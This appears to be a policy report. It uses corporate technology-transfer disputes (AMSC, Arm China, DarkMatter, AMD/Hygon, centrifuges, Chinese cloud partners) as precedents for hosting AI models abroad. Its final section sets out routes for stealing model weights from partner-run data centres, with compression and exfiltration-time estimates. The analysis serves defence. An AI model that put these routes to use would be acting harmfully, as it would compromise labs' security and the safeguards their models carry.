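Sinovel denied the theft. According to Power Magazine, it said that its own research had produced the disputed feature, which keeps a turbine running when grid voltage dips, and that AMSC's products had fallen short of the contract. In court, Sinovel also argued that AMSC had failed to protect its code. A US jury rejected Sinovel's defense in 2018.

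AMSC got results faster in some countries than in others. In September 2011, six months after the download, an Austrian court sentenced Karabasevic to 12 months in jail and two years of probation and ordered him to pay €200,000 in damages, according to North American Windpower's *Ex-AMSC Engineer Sentenced To Jail For Industrial Espionage*.

In China, AMSC spent years arguing about where it could sue. It filed its smallest claim, a copyright case for about $200,000, with a court in Hainan province. Sinovel replied that the contracts required disputes to go to the Beijing Arbitration Commission, according to WBUR (2012). The court dismissed the case, and a higher court in Hainan upheld the dismissal, according to AMSC (2013). The Supreme People's Court later sided with AMSC in two copyright cases and sent them back to the courts where they began. In its review of fiscal 2013, which ended three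 years after the theft, AMSC reported that it was still waiting for a first hearing in either case.

American prosecutors charged Sinovel in June 2013, with help from the companies that had built the Massachusetts turbines. The prosecutors later said that Sinovel "fled from the United States" that year to avoid prosecution, according to BloombergQuint's *Sinovel Must Pay $59 Million as Punishment in Trade Secrets Case*. A jury convicted the company in January 2018. In July the judge put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million and fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the legal maximum, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. The fine went to the government, but Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million in a settlement signed three days before the sentence. AMSC later confirmed that Sinovel had paid the last $25 million in a second installment.

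The settlement, reached seven years after the theft, also gave Sinovel a license to AMSC's software for one common type of turbine, so AMSC was partly being paid to permit a use it had failed to stop. The license includes source code for the C12 control software, which Karabasevic had admitted downloading. For the PM3000 power converter software, the subject of the American case, Sinovel may use only the compiled version that machines run, and AMSC kept its claims over the source code.

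### Arm China

Arm, a British company owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, designs processors and licenses the designs to chipmakers. In 2018 it sold a majority stake in its Chinese business to Chinese investors. Arm licenses its designs to Chinese customers only through the resulting venture, Arm China, which also develops its own designs, according to SoftBank Group's copy of a 2022 shareholder statement.

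Arm's main worry was the venture's chief executive, Allen Wu. By 2020, Arm and several other investors had accused Wu of using his job to attract investment in his own firm, including by offering Arm China's customers discounts if they invested. The board voted 7–1 to remove him, according to *The Semiconductor Heist of the Century*, a commentary by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

Wu stayed because he had the company seal, or chop. Chinese companies use this stamp to sign documents, and whoever holds it can commit the company to contracts. Wu also reportedly hired guards to keep Arm's executives and the venture's directors out of the building (eeNews Analog, *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO*). Arm could no longer audit the venture. That may have contributed to the failure of Nvidia's $40 billion bid for Arm, and it complicated SoftBank's plan to list Arm on the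 stock market.

Arm regained control of Arm China through a local registration office. On April 28, 2022, Arm China registered Liu Renchen with Shenzhen's market regulator as its new legal representative, the person Chinese law recognizes as acting for a company. The authorities issued Liu a new seal and business license, according to an Arm spokesperson in Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced*.

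Replacing the chief executive required both shareholder votes and the authorities' help. Arm and SoftBank made the change together with the Chinese investment firm HOPU, and the three held a majority, according to Arm (2022). Liu, one of the two new chief executives, sat on Shenzhen's political advisory committee, and the other, Eric Chen, had led SoftBank's negotiations with the Chinese government. Che wrote in *SoftBank wins key corporate battle* that the dispute ended with the government's apparent help.

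*Battle for Control of Arm's China JV Rages On* (Garrett Li, 2022) reports that Wu maintained that nobody had ever dismissed him and that the new appointments were invalid. It also reports that in May he still held the old seal and controlled the company's websites and social media accounts, so Arm China opened a new account on the social network Weibo.

The documented complaints concern Wu's investments and his refusal to leave, not stolen processor designs, although SemiAnalysis called the affair a heist. The license between Arm and Arm China remained in force, unchanged, after the dispute. As far as the public record shows, Arm failed to control the company, but Arm China did not break the license.

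### CyberPoint and DarkMatter

CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, gave the UAE government training and support for cyber operations from about 2009. Some of this work was hacking for intelligence purposes, which counts as a defense service under US law, so CyberPoint needed the State Department's approval. The UAE government also signed the agreements.

The 2014 agreement barred the parties from hacking Americans and from passing services or information to third parties without US consent. A US agency also had to approve in advance any presentation about hacking. These terms appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), in which three former CyberPoint managers admitted what they had done. The prosecution agreement does not name the companies, but the U.S. Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023) does.

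The US government evidently feared that the UAE would use these skills against Americans or pass them to someone else, and both seem to have happened. According to *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021), the program reportedly collected Americans' communications, including Michelle Obama's emails, while CyberPoint still ran it under license.

In late 2015, the UAE government began shifting the work from CyberPoint to DarkMatter, an Emirati competitor. DarkMatter did not have enough hacking expertise for the job, so it offered CyberPoint's managers higher pay to join. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke accepted and recruited former colleagues. The new group worked in the same building as before and used the same terminals and computer systems.

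CyberPoint had told the three, orally and in writing, that they would need their own US license, but they never applied for one. In January and February 2016, while staff of both companies worked side by side, the three got CyberPoint employees to reveal restricted details, though some of those employees objected. DarkMatter then spent more than $2 million on hacking tools from two American companies. Its staff built the tools into Karma, a system that could take data from a phone without its owner clicking on anything. Karma's second version worked in 90% to 95% of attempts until the phone's maker updated its software in August 2017.

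In September 2021 the three men settled with the US government. They agreed to pay a total of $1,685,000, based on their earnings at DarkMatter. They also agreed never again to work for the UAE's security agencies or for companies that hack for those agencies. In return, prosecutors would drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms. In 2022 Baier also accepted a ban of at least three years from activities covered by US arms export rules.

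None of this restored the position of CyberPoint, which had lost the contract nearly six years earlier. The money went to the US government, and the settlement bound three individuals but not DarkMatter.

Van Grack and Folio, both former Justice Department lawyers, attribute the lenient terms to the difficulty of proving intent. The defendants could have argued that they had done similar work at CyberPoint and believed it was legal, and many colleagues had done the same. Van Grack and Folio expect prosecutors to be harsher next time, since a senior official has cited the case as an example of treating the transfer of "human knowledge" as an export. US law can therefore cover know-how that people carry in their heads. But it applied most strongly to the American staff, and prosecutors acted only after DarkMatter had used the skills for almost four years.

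### GE and AVIC: a separation that may have held

In January 2011 GE signed an agreement to form a joint venture in civil avionics (aircraft electronics) with the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned group that also builds military aircraft. The venture, now called Aviage Systems, would supply an integrated system as the backbone of an airplane's networks and electronics, according to GE Aerospace's *GE and AVIC Sign Agreement for Integrated Avionics Joint Venture* (2011). The danger was that the technology would end up in Chinese military aircraft.

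GE's contract bars the venture from supporting any military application, and independent outsiders audit the venture, according to GE Aerospace. GE agreed to transfer its system for running many aircraft functions on shared computers but withheld its synthetic vision technology, which gives pilots a computer-generated view of the terrain.

The venture has done the civil work it was meant to do, supplying the central avionics for China's C919 airliner, which first flew in 2017. GE supplied the flight management system and several other parts through the venture, according to GE Aerospace's *GE Aviation Provides Advanced Systems* (2017). GE and AVIC still own half each, and Comac, the C919's maker, has signed a letter of intent to use Aviage's core avionics in its larger C929, as the South China Morning Post reported. There is no known dispute like those involving Kawasaki or AMSC.

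That is modest evidence, because the description of the safeguards comes from GE, which had every reason to reassure American critics, and the audit results are not public. GE also said only that the transferred technology had "no immediate application for military aircraft," which does not rule out a later one. Auditors can check which products the venture sells and to whom, but it is much harder to check what an engineer remembers after moving to another part of AVIC. A breach could also stay secret, because outsiders seldom inspect the electronics of a Chinese fighter jet. The contract may well have kept the venture's products civilian, but it is unknown whether it also kept the underlying skills in civilian use.

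GE probably has leverage over Comac beyond its contract. It has supplied Comac with engines and avionics for more than 20 years, as GE Aerospace notes, and Comac still needs both. If Comac openly breached the contract, it would put that supply at risk.

### Which terms made a difference

| Dispute | Main protection | How it failed | Result for the foreign side | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
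| Kawasaki | Intellectual property clauses | Partner said the later trains were its own work | None known | No case brought |
| AMSC | Encryption and supply contracts | Customer paid an AMSC engineer | $57.5 million; fine for Sinovel | Over 7 years |
| Arm China | Board's power to dismiss the chief executive | Chief executive kept the seal | New management and seal | About 2 years |
| CyberPoint | US license limiting use and transfer | Managers joined a competitor | Penalties paid to the US government | Almost 6 years |

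Limits on use were easiest to enforce when outsiders could see and recognize a breach. AMSC could compare the software in a turbine with its own code. Kawasaki would have had to show which parts of a redesigned train still came from its engineers, and the UAE's hacking was secret. Theft of an AI lab's model weights would be more like AMSC's case, because the lab could compare the copy with the original, though it would first have to find the copy. If a partner learned to run its own cluster better by watching the lab's engineers for years, the lab would have much less to compare.

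Control of a venture depended on practical powers as well as votes. Arm's side won the board vote but could not enter the building, because Wu controlled the company seal and the guards. In a data center, the nearest equivalents are the administrator accounts, the door badges and the right to send people home. A lab that holds these powers only on paper could be locked out as Arm was, with the host state's officials deciding who gets back in.

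Restrictions on staff were the weakest protection, even though people carried the knowledge in two of the four disputes. Karabasevic's prison sentence did not retrieve the code. CyberPoint's recorded warnings relied on export law, not on any promise by the managers to stay away from competitors. Such a promise might have slowed DarkMatter, but the customer wanted the managers to move, and an Emirati court would probably have had to enforce the promise. Job changes are also a normal way for know-how to spread, as the study of Chinese carmakers found, and most of them are legal.

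The choice of court mattered mainly because it determined who could be made to pay. AMSC got little from its Chinese lawsuits for years, partly because its own contracts named an arbitration body in Beijing. Sinovel's turbines in Massachusetts gave American prosecutors evidence and a crime in the United States. The 2018 settlement sends new disputes to arbitration in Hong Kong, before three arbitrators, in English and Chinese, which suggests that AMSC had come to care about this clause. Foreign courts can more easily enforce rulings against a partner that sells or has assets abroad. A hosting partner that serves only its own government may have little outside the host state for a court to seize.

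Partners' continuing dependence on their suppliers protected some suppliers, but it gave Sinovel a motive to steal. Comac needs GE's engines, and Arm China would have little to sell without Arm's designs. But Arm China was also Arm's only sales channel in the country, so Arm could not cut it off without losing its own Chinese business. Sinovel had promised or already owed AMSC more than $800 million, and it allegedly offered Karabasevic $1.7 million for the code that would let it stop paying. Dependence deters theft when the partner would still need the supplier afterwards. Model weights go out of date, so a partner that wants each new model has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab. That reason weakens if the model it could take today is good enough for its purposes.

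## Did it work to keep the core technology or the keys away from the partner?

Some owners kept the most valuable part of their technology out of the partner's reach instead of relying on the partner's promises. AMD withheld the editable design of its processor from its Chinese partner, Russia sold China sealed centrifuges, and Apple says it alone controls the encryption keys to its Chinese users' data. There is no public proof that any of these barriers failed. But AMD's partner and China's nuclear industry later built their own products. The worst known loss of centrifuge technology happened at a subcontractor in Amsterdam, whose staff needed the drawings for their work.

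### AMD's two companies in Chengdu

AMD, an American chip designer, and its larger rival Intel make nearly all of the world's x86 processors, which run most personal computers and servers. In February 2016, when AMD was struggling financially and its shares cost less than $2, it agreed to license its new processor design, Zen, to a venture with Chinese investors for $293 million plus royalties. O'Keeffe and Spegele (2019) reported in *How a Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the 'Keys'*, for The Wall Street Journal, that the main partner was Sugon, a supercomputer maker that also supplied China's military.

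The partners used two companies in Chengdu. AMD owned 51% of Haiguang Microelectronics, which held the licensed technology and managed manufacturing. AMD owned only 30% of Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design, which adapted the processor for Chinese customers and sold it. A Chinese parent company owned the rest of both, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*. That parent is now listed in Shanghai as Hygon.

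This split gave AMD a majority in the company that handled its technology. The Chinese side could still call the finished chip domestic because a Chinese-controlled company had designed it.

The license fees were higher than the figure AMD announced. Hygon's *关于海光信息技术股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的第二轮审核问询函之回复报告* (2022), a reply to questions from the Shanghai stock exchange, lists $71 million owed to AMD by the production company and $309 million by the design company. The $380 million total covered graphics chips as well as ordinary processors. Hygon now sells accelerators for AI and scientific computing alongside its processors.

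AMD's main barrier was the RTL (register transfer level) code, in which engineers describe a processor's logic before software turns it into a physical layout. A company with this code can change the processor and develop it further, while one with only the layout can have the chip manufactured but will struggle to alter its inner workings. Tom's Hardware first reported that the venture had received the RTL. Its corrected article, *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (2019), reports that AMD said it had not transferred the code. The venture could modify some parts of the design, but AMD would not specify which.

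AMD also removed the encryption features, which would have required an export license, and the Chinese side added its own. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, described the deal as a license for a single generation, so it did not cover Zen 2 or later designs. In a statement reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*, AMD's top lawyer mentioned "significant protections" against reverse engineering but did not describe them.

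### Two accounts of what China gained

Current and former security officials told O'Keeffe and Spegele that AMD had designed the two-company structure to get around US rules. Robert Spalding, a retired general who had worked on the issue at the White House, called the technology "the keys to the kingdom." The Pentagon tried for years to have the deal reviewed by the committee that oversees foreign investments, but the Treasury, which leads the committee, agreed with AMD that the committee had no authority over this type of overseas venture.

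AMD replied that it had briefed several agencies from 2015 onward and that none had objected. It also said the Commerce Department had told it before any transfer that the technology was not restricted. But in June 2017, the department wrote to AMD that it suspected a violation of export controls. *AMD Denies Improperly Giving Sensitive Chip Technology to China* (Pressman, 2019) reports that the Journal stood by its story.

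Stewart Randall, a consultant who works with Chinese chip designers, thought the Journal had fallen for marketing. In TechNode's *Did AMD really give away keys to the kingdom* (2019), he argued that no intellectual property had really changed hands and that the venture mainly let Sugon present AMD's chips as Chinese. China also had another route to x86 technology through a venture that Shanghai's government formed in 2013 with VIA, a Taiwanese firm that holds its own x86 license.

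The two accounts are partly about different things. AMD may well have kept its code secret while its partner's engineers learned a great deal by taking a modern processor from design to sale. Hygon's underwriter, CITIC Securities, wrote in 2022 that Hygon had gone through the whole design process with its first chip and largely mastered each core step. CITIC was helping to sell Hygon's shares, so it had a reason to exaggerate. But Sun Ninghui, who headed a Chinese research institute close to Sugon, had described the same aim years earlier. Sun compared it to China's approach to high-speed trains, which was to bring in a foreign technology, absorb it, then improve on it.

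AMD's 51% stake in the production company also gave it less control than a majority stake usually does. By 2022 Hygon treated the production company as a subsidiary in its accounts and supplied all of that company's operating funds. Major board decisions needed the votes of three-quarters of the directors. More than two dozen of the production company's engineers and managers signed up to buy Hygon shares through a staff plan, according to Hygon's listing notice, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2022). The company that AMD had set up to guard its technology therefore employed people who stood to gain if Hygon did well.

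### The blacklisting and what Hygon built afterwards

On June 21, 2019, the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Sugon, Hygon and both Chengdu companies to the Entity List. The department said it did so because Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses and users of its computers. American firms need a license to supply anyone on the list, and the department would normally refuse one for these companies. AMD stopped its technical help but lost little money by doing so, because it had already earned $286 million in license revenue from the venture by March of that year.

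The Entity List did not cancel the license, and Hygon kept using the technology it already had. Its first processor, Dhyana, was nearly identical to AMD's Epyc server chip and went on sale in May 2018. The second followed in April 2020. Hygon compared it with six Intel server chips from the same year. On integer arithmetic, Intel's chips ranged from 1% slower to 13% faster. The comparison is rough because Hygon estimated Intel's scores by halving results from machines with twice as many processors.

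The second chip is poor evidence that Hygon could manage without AMD. Hygon sent the first samples to a customer in June 2019, the month of the blacklisting, so its engineers had done most of the design work while AMD could still help. Later chips are a better test, and they have sold well. Hygon's revenue rose from 379 million yuan in 2019 to 14.4 billion yuan (about $2 billion) in 2025, according to its *2025年度 环境、社会和公司治理(ESG)报告* (2026).

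Whether those later designs depart from AMD's is disputed. Hygon told investors in its listing notice that its technology had diverged from AMD's, but it attributed this to AMD updating its own designs, which doesn't show that Hygon had moved far from Zen. Hygon also warned in the notice that losing its license from AMD could seriously damage its business.

TechRadar's *Chinese CPU vendor swaps AMD Zen architecture for homegrown one* reports that Hygon's next server processor, the 128-core C86-5G, will supposedly abandon Zen completely after five years of domestic work. Hygon has not disclosed the chip's internal design and describes it only as "upgraded again," according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker readies 128-core, 512-thread CPU with AVX-512 and 16-channel DDR5-5600 support*. heise online's *Hygon C86-5G* says that Hygon's current processors are probably still based on Zen.

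Programmers who adapt software to new chips have left some clues about where Hygon's recent designs came from. In March 2026 Pilgrim, a maintainer of LLVM, a widely used tool for turning programs into machine instructions, had to choose timing tables for three recent Hygon models. In *Hygon Processors Initial enablement*, Pilgrim (2026) wrote that two seemed "pretty close" to AMD's Zen 2 and the third close to Zen 4. AMD says it never licensed either design to Hygon. Hygon's engineers may have reached similar results independently, learned from AMD's public manuals or copied something. The comparison can't settle which, because it covers only how the chips behave, and Pilgrim wanted only an approximation until Hygon supplied its own tables. Hygon has changed at least the way the cores are grouped on the chip, according to *Add support for Hygon Family 18h model 4h~8h processors* (Fu, 2026),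 a set of changes to the Linux operating system.

Hygon is still behind AMD. Its previous generation reportedly did 15% more work per clock cycle than its first design, and its new C86-5G should add another 17%, for a total gain of about 35% over the first design. heise online puts that at roughly the level of Zen 3, which AMD began selling in 2020. Mujtaba's *Hygon Lays Out Ground-Breaking Plans For China's Domestic Tech Market* reports that production of the new chips should start in 2026 or 2027. By this measure Hygon would be about six years behind AMD, compared with about one year when Dhyana went on sale. Hygon claims that the new chip will rival Intel's Xeon 6, which is much newer than Zen 3, but nobody outside the company has published tests of it.

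AMD's refusal to share its code and later designs probably helped widen the gap, as did the blacklisting, which ended AMD's technical help. Later US rules also prevent the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Hygon's chips. These barriers overlap, so their effects are hard to separate. As far as outsiders can tell, AMD kept its secret, but its partner still built a business worth billions of yuan a year on one generation of AMD's technology.

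### Centrifuges that the buyer may not open

Owners of uranium centrifuges have withheld far more from their customers than AMD did. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outward, and operators draw off the gas richer in lighter atoms, which reactors need. Thousands of machines repeat this step until the concentration is high enough. The same technology can produce material for a bomb, so governments treat the details of the rotor and bearings as state secrets.

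In "black box" supply, the buyer runs sealed centrifuges that it may not open. The supplier builds them in its own factories and controls their installation. The buyer provides the building, electricity and uranium, and monitors the machines from outside. This is practical because a good centrifuge can spin for decades without maintenance. When one fails, the operators can shut it off and leave it in place, so their technicians don't need to open it. An AI cluster is harder to seal because technicians have to replace failed parts all the time.

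Urenco, a company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up in the early 1970s, opened a centrifuge plant in New Mexico in 2010. The French company Areva, now called Orano, began using the same type of centrifuge at its Georges Besse II plant in 2011. Both plants got their centrifuges from Enrichment Technology Company, which Urenco and Areva have owned equally since 2006, and run them as black boxes.

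No leak from either plant is publicly known, but neither was a hard test of whether the technology could be kept from a partner. Urenco owns the American plant, so it had no local partner there, and the United States had been developing its own centrifuges for decades. France already had nuclear weapons and another way to enrich uranium. Once Areva owned half of the manufacturer, it had little to gain by copying machines it could order.

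China had more reason to want the design. From the 1990s Russia supplied sealed centrifuges for plants at Hanzhong and Lanzhou. In 2013 the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation announced that it was running centrifuges of its own design at Lanzhou. China has since expanded mainly with its own machines and no longer needs Russian ones to add capacity.

It is unclear whether the Russian centrifuges helped China develop its own. Chinese scientists had been researching the technology for decades before the first delivery and might have succeeded without it. By 2013 Chinese operators had about 15 years of experience running Russian machines, which would have taught them a lot about running a large plant even if nobody broke a seal. Someone may have opened a machine in secret, though no public evidence shows this. The seals could at most have delayed China, and the length of any delay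 is unknown.

### How Khan got the drawings

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, could learn about centrifuge designs without opening a sealed machine. In 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that subcontracted for Urenco's Dutch partner. FDO helped develop the centrifuges, so it handled documents that a customer running a plant would never see. In 1974 Khan helped translate secret German designs and spent about two weeks at the enrichment site in Almelo.

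Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that supplied the parts, so Pakistan could order components from the same European firms. Pakistan was enriching uranium within a few years and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly served the summons.

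Secrecy failed completely in this case. Urenco's customers didn't need the drawings to run a centrifuge, but the firms that developed it did, so any one careless firm among them could expose the designs. An AI lab that keeps its code from a hosting partner has the same weakness if it shows the code to a contractor that helps tune its software.

The drawings alone did not give Pakistan a working plant. Its engineers still had to obtain special steel, make precise parts and get thousands of machines to run together. Stolen model weights would be much easier to use.

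### Foreign clouds with Chinese operators

China does not let foreign companies run public cloud services there on their own, so Microsoft, Amazon and Apple have each handed the operation of a service to a Chinese company. These arrangements are the closest precedent for AI hosting because the partner works on the owner's live systems every day.

Microsoft licensed its Azure cloud to 21Vianet, a Beijing data center company, which has sold it commercially since 2014. The Chinese version is physically separate from Azure in the rest of the world, and 21Vianet holds the administrator accounts. According to Microsoft, its own engineers can reach systems that hold customer data only when 21Vianet grants them temporary access, and 21Vianet supervises the work.

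A Chinese company called Sinnet runs Amazon's cloud in Beijing. In 2017 Sinnet agreed to buy the physical equipment for up to 2 billion yuan, then about $300 million. Amazon said at the time that it still owned the intellectual property and that Chinese law required the sale. A different Chinese company operates Amazon's cloud in Ningxia.

In February 2018, Apple moved the iCloud accounts of its mainland Chinese users to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government, and began storing the encryption keys for those accounts in China. Apple says it controls the keys and GCBD does not have them. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the keys were in the same data center as the data and that Chinese state employees managed the computers. It also reported that China had not approved the key-storage devices Apple used elsewhere, so Apple had built its own.

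| | Azure, 21Vianet | Amazon's Beijing cloud, Sinnet | iCloud, GCBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and machines | 21Vianet runs them | Sinnet runs them and bought the equipment | State employees run the machines |
| Administrator access | 21Vianet; Microsoft under supervision | Sinnet; Amazon's remaining access unclear | Split between GCBD and Apple; details not public |
| Encryption keys | In China; customers can manage their own | In China; customers can manage their own | In China; Apple says it controls them |

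There is no public evidence that 21Vianet or Sinnet has copied the cloud software, and neither has used it to launch a major rival. This may not be because the technology was withheld. Both were data center companies that earned money from the foreign service, so they had little to gain by undermining it and perhaps lacked the engineers to develop a copy. Cloud software also changes constantly, so a stolen version would soon be out of date. China's cloud industry caught up without needing these partnerships, as Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei built large clouds of their own without operating Microsoft's or Amazon's.

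Apple's case is about customers' data rather than its own technology, and the Times found no proof that the Chinese government had used GCBD to read that data. But GCBD is a party to the user agreement, which gives it rights to the data, so the authorities can demand the data from a Chinese company under Chinese law. Apple has also handed over the contents of some accounts in response to legal requests. Control of the keys can stop a technician from browsing files, but it offers much less protection when the host state can order the holder of the keys to use them. Apple's keys are also in a building that someone else runs, so their safety depends on how well Apple's devices resist people who have physical access to them.

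Microsoft handled OpenAI's models more cautiously than its ordinary cloud software. In 2024 it said that eligible customers in China could use the models through Azure regions outside the country, so it could offer them without putting the weights in a data center run by 21Vianet. China's rules for AI services and political pressure from Washington may explain this choice just as well as fear of theft does.

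## How could model weights leave a site that a partner helps to run?

A lab that serves a model from a partner's building has to put a usable copy of the weights there. That copy could leave over the network after a break-in, through someone with administrator rights or physical access to the machines, through tampered equipment, or by order of the host state. The most detailed public estimate of how long a theft would take covers only an outsider who sends the weights out over the network. A hosting partner has people inside the building, who may be able to get a copy much faster.

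### Who has the access

RAND (2024), an American research institute, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. They range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against other kinds of targets. For a site with a hosting partner, they come down to five main routes:

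| Route | Access the thief needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in over the network | A path from outside to a machine with readable weights | Nobody by right, but whoever runs the machines or the network can leave a gap |
| Administrator rights | An account that can read storage or change permissions | Operator of the machines; the tenant's own staff |
| Physical access | Time alone with servers or drives | Operator of the building; repair technicians |
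| Tampered equipment | A chance to alter parts before or after delivery | Owner of the chips; suppliers; repair technicians |
| Order of the host state | Legal or armed power over people at the site | The host state, through any local company or employee |

RAND's experts broadly agreed on how feasible ordinary hacking is, but their estimates varied widely for physical access, supply chain attacks and the recruitment of insiders, which are the routes most open to a hosting partner.

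An attacker can break in over the network without the partner's help if the partner is careless. A small configuration mistake at a company that hosts AI for others can give an attacker a way to the weights, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Inference adds to the exposure. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that labs run it on rented chips and in shared data centers in many places, and that each copy of the model stays the same over millions of requests. A thief therefore has many sites to try and can copy the weights slowly.

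An administrator can read a machine's storage and decide who else may do so. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists employees and contractors with such privileges among the threats to weights, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Insiders can be recruited with bribes, as when Sinovel hired AMSC's engineer. At Stargate UAE, the administrator accounts probably belong to the operators, OpenAI and Oracle. If xAI and Humain do operate data centers together, Humain's staff may also have such accounts.

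The company that operates a data center can usually physically access the machines even without a password. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) considers data centers where customers install their own servers and the operator supplies only power and network connections. Even there, the operator could add hardware to a server to read the data moving through it. Frequent repairs make physical access harder to police, because a technician who carries a drive out of the building may be doing routine work.

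Someone can also alter equipment in a factory, a warehouse or a repair shop. The owner of the chips, probably G42 at Stargate UAE, has a good opportunity to do this because it buys and stores them. Tampering can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) showed that altered hardware can leak a model's weights, but the tests used wireless devices, which are very different from data center machines.

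A hosting partner could also make better use of a stolen copy than most thieves. RAND notes that running a stolen model takes computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which a thief might work out from the weights. A partner that owns the chips has the computing power, and the lab's software for serving the model is on the same site. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that whoever has the weights could also strip out the model's safeguards.

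### How long would it take over the network?

Sending a one-terabyte copy of a trillion-weight model takes 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, about the speed of a home broadband connection, and 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

The slower rate, 1 megabit per second, is more realistic for a thief who wants to stay hidden. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that a typical user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. A service with 100 million such users would send out about 280 megabits per second on average. An extra 100 megabits per second would raise its traffic by more than a third, which the lab should notice. An extra 1 megabit per second would raise it by less than half a percent. But the theft would then take 93 days, which is a long time to go undetected, and the lab may release a better model before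 the thief has finished.

Brown and colleagues tested how much compressing the weights first would help a thief. Companies already compress models to cut running costs, but they need the compressed models to work immediately, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training.

The researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight. They then trained the compressed model on a billion tokens (word fragments), about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original. The resulting model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model given the same training from random weights scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing. The ability therefore came from the compressed weights rather than the extra training.

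The paper calls this 16-fold compression, counting from weights stored at 16 bits each. Many labs already store weights more compactly when they serve a model. Starting from one byte, or 8 bits, the saving is about sevenfold:

| Copy of a trillion-weight model | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight | 1,000 GB | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 1.15 bits per weight | 144 GB | 3 hours | 13 days |

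It is uncertain whether a much larger model would lose as little performance from this treatment. The score of Qwen2-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3 bits per weight and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. The researchers gave this model only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison is not quite fair. At 3 bits per weight, the theft in the example would take 35 days at the slower rate.

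Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They compressed Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, to 0.1 bits per weight, and the result stayed numerically close to the original. At that compression, a trillion-weight model would take 28 hours to send at 1 megabit per second. But they did not test whether the compressed Llama model could still answer questions, so sending a working model this quickly is only a possibility.

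### What the study assumes about the thief

The paper also estimates how long it would take to steal a model about the size of GPT-4, assumed to have 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. The thief has already broken into the server and can read the weights, but the lab inspects all outgoing traffic. The thief therefore has to hide the weights in the model's ordinary replies to accounts that the thief controls. The time needed is:

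days = size after compression ÷ (data sent to each account per day × number of accounts × share of that data that can hide weights)

The paper assumes that a thief has up to 200,000 accounts and can use up to a tenth of the data. If the replies contain only text, stealing the model would take 6,000 days uncompressed or 188 days with 32-fold compression, on its figures. If each user also receives one image a day, those times fall to 118 days and less than four days.

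Compression matters less in the second case than the drop in days suggests. The researchers assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which gives the thief an 89% chance of finishing even without compression. With text alone, compression raises that chance from about 0.2% to 83%. These results depend heavily on the detection rate, which the researchers chose for illustration and kept constant however active the thief was. A lab might well notice 200,000 fake accounts sooner. The thief would also probably end up with a weaker model, because 32-fold compression leaves half a bit per weight, and the small Qwen model scored only 48.4% at slightly more than that.

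For overseas hosting, the paper's most important assumption is that the thief is not in the building and so can't copy the weights to a USB drive. That assumption fails with a hosting partner, whose staff work there. They could copy a terabyte to a fast portable drive in less than an hour, without compressing the weights or hiding them in a chatbot's replies. The partner may also control the network equipment that is supposed to limit outgoing data.

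An insider's main obstacle is getting a readable copy of the weights. A building technician could take an encrypted drive but shouldn't have the key needed to read it. An administrator might be able to read the weights but not get them past the limits on outgoing traffic. If the two worked together, the administrator could provide the key or a readable copy, and the technician could carry the drive out. Giving one company physical access and another control of the systems, as the partners at Stargate UAE seem to plan, therefore helps only as long as their employees don't cooperate.

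### Orders from the host state

A host state can use its official powers rather than break in. It can send officials to search the building or seize machines, or order the partner to hand over whatever the partner can access. It may also be able to forbid the partner from telling the lab.

RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign spy agency working in secret. RAND adds that organizations will find it significantly harder to protect their weights if they are based in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. A lab's site in such a country is in much the same position, even if the lab's headquarters are in California. RAND doesn't estimate how much harder it would be to protect the weights.

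The partner can only give officials the access it has. If G42 has no administrator accounts at Stargate UAE, it could let officials into the building but could not log in for them. The officials might then turn to OpenAI's or Oracle's employees in the country, who would have to choose between obeying their employer and obeying the local police. Keys held outside the country would be harder to obtain by legal order, but officials with physical access to the machines could still try to extract the weights directly.

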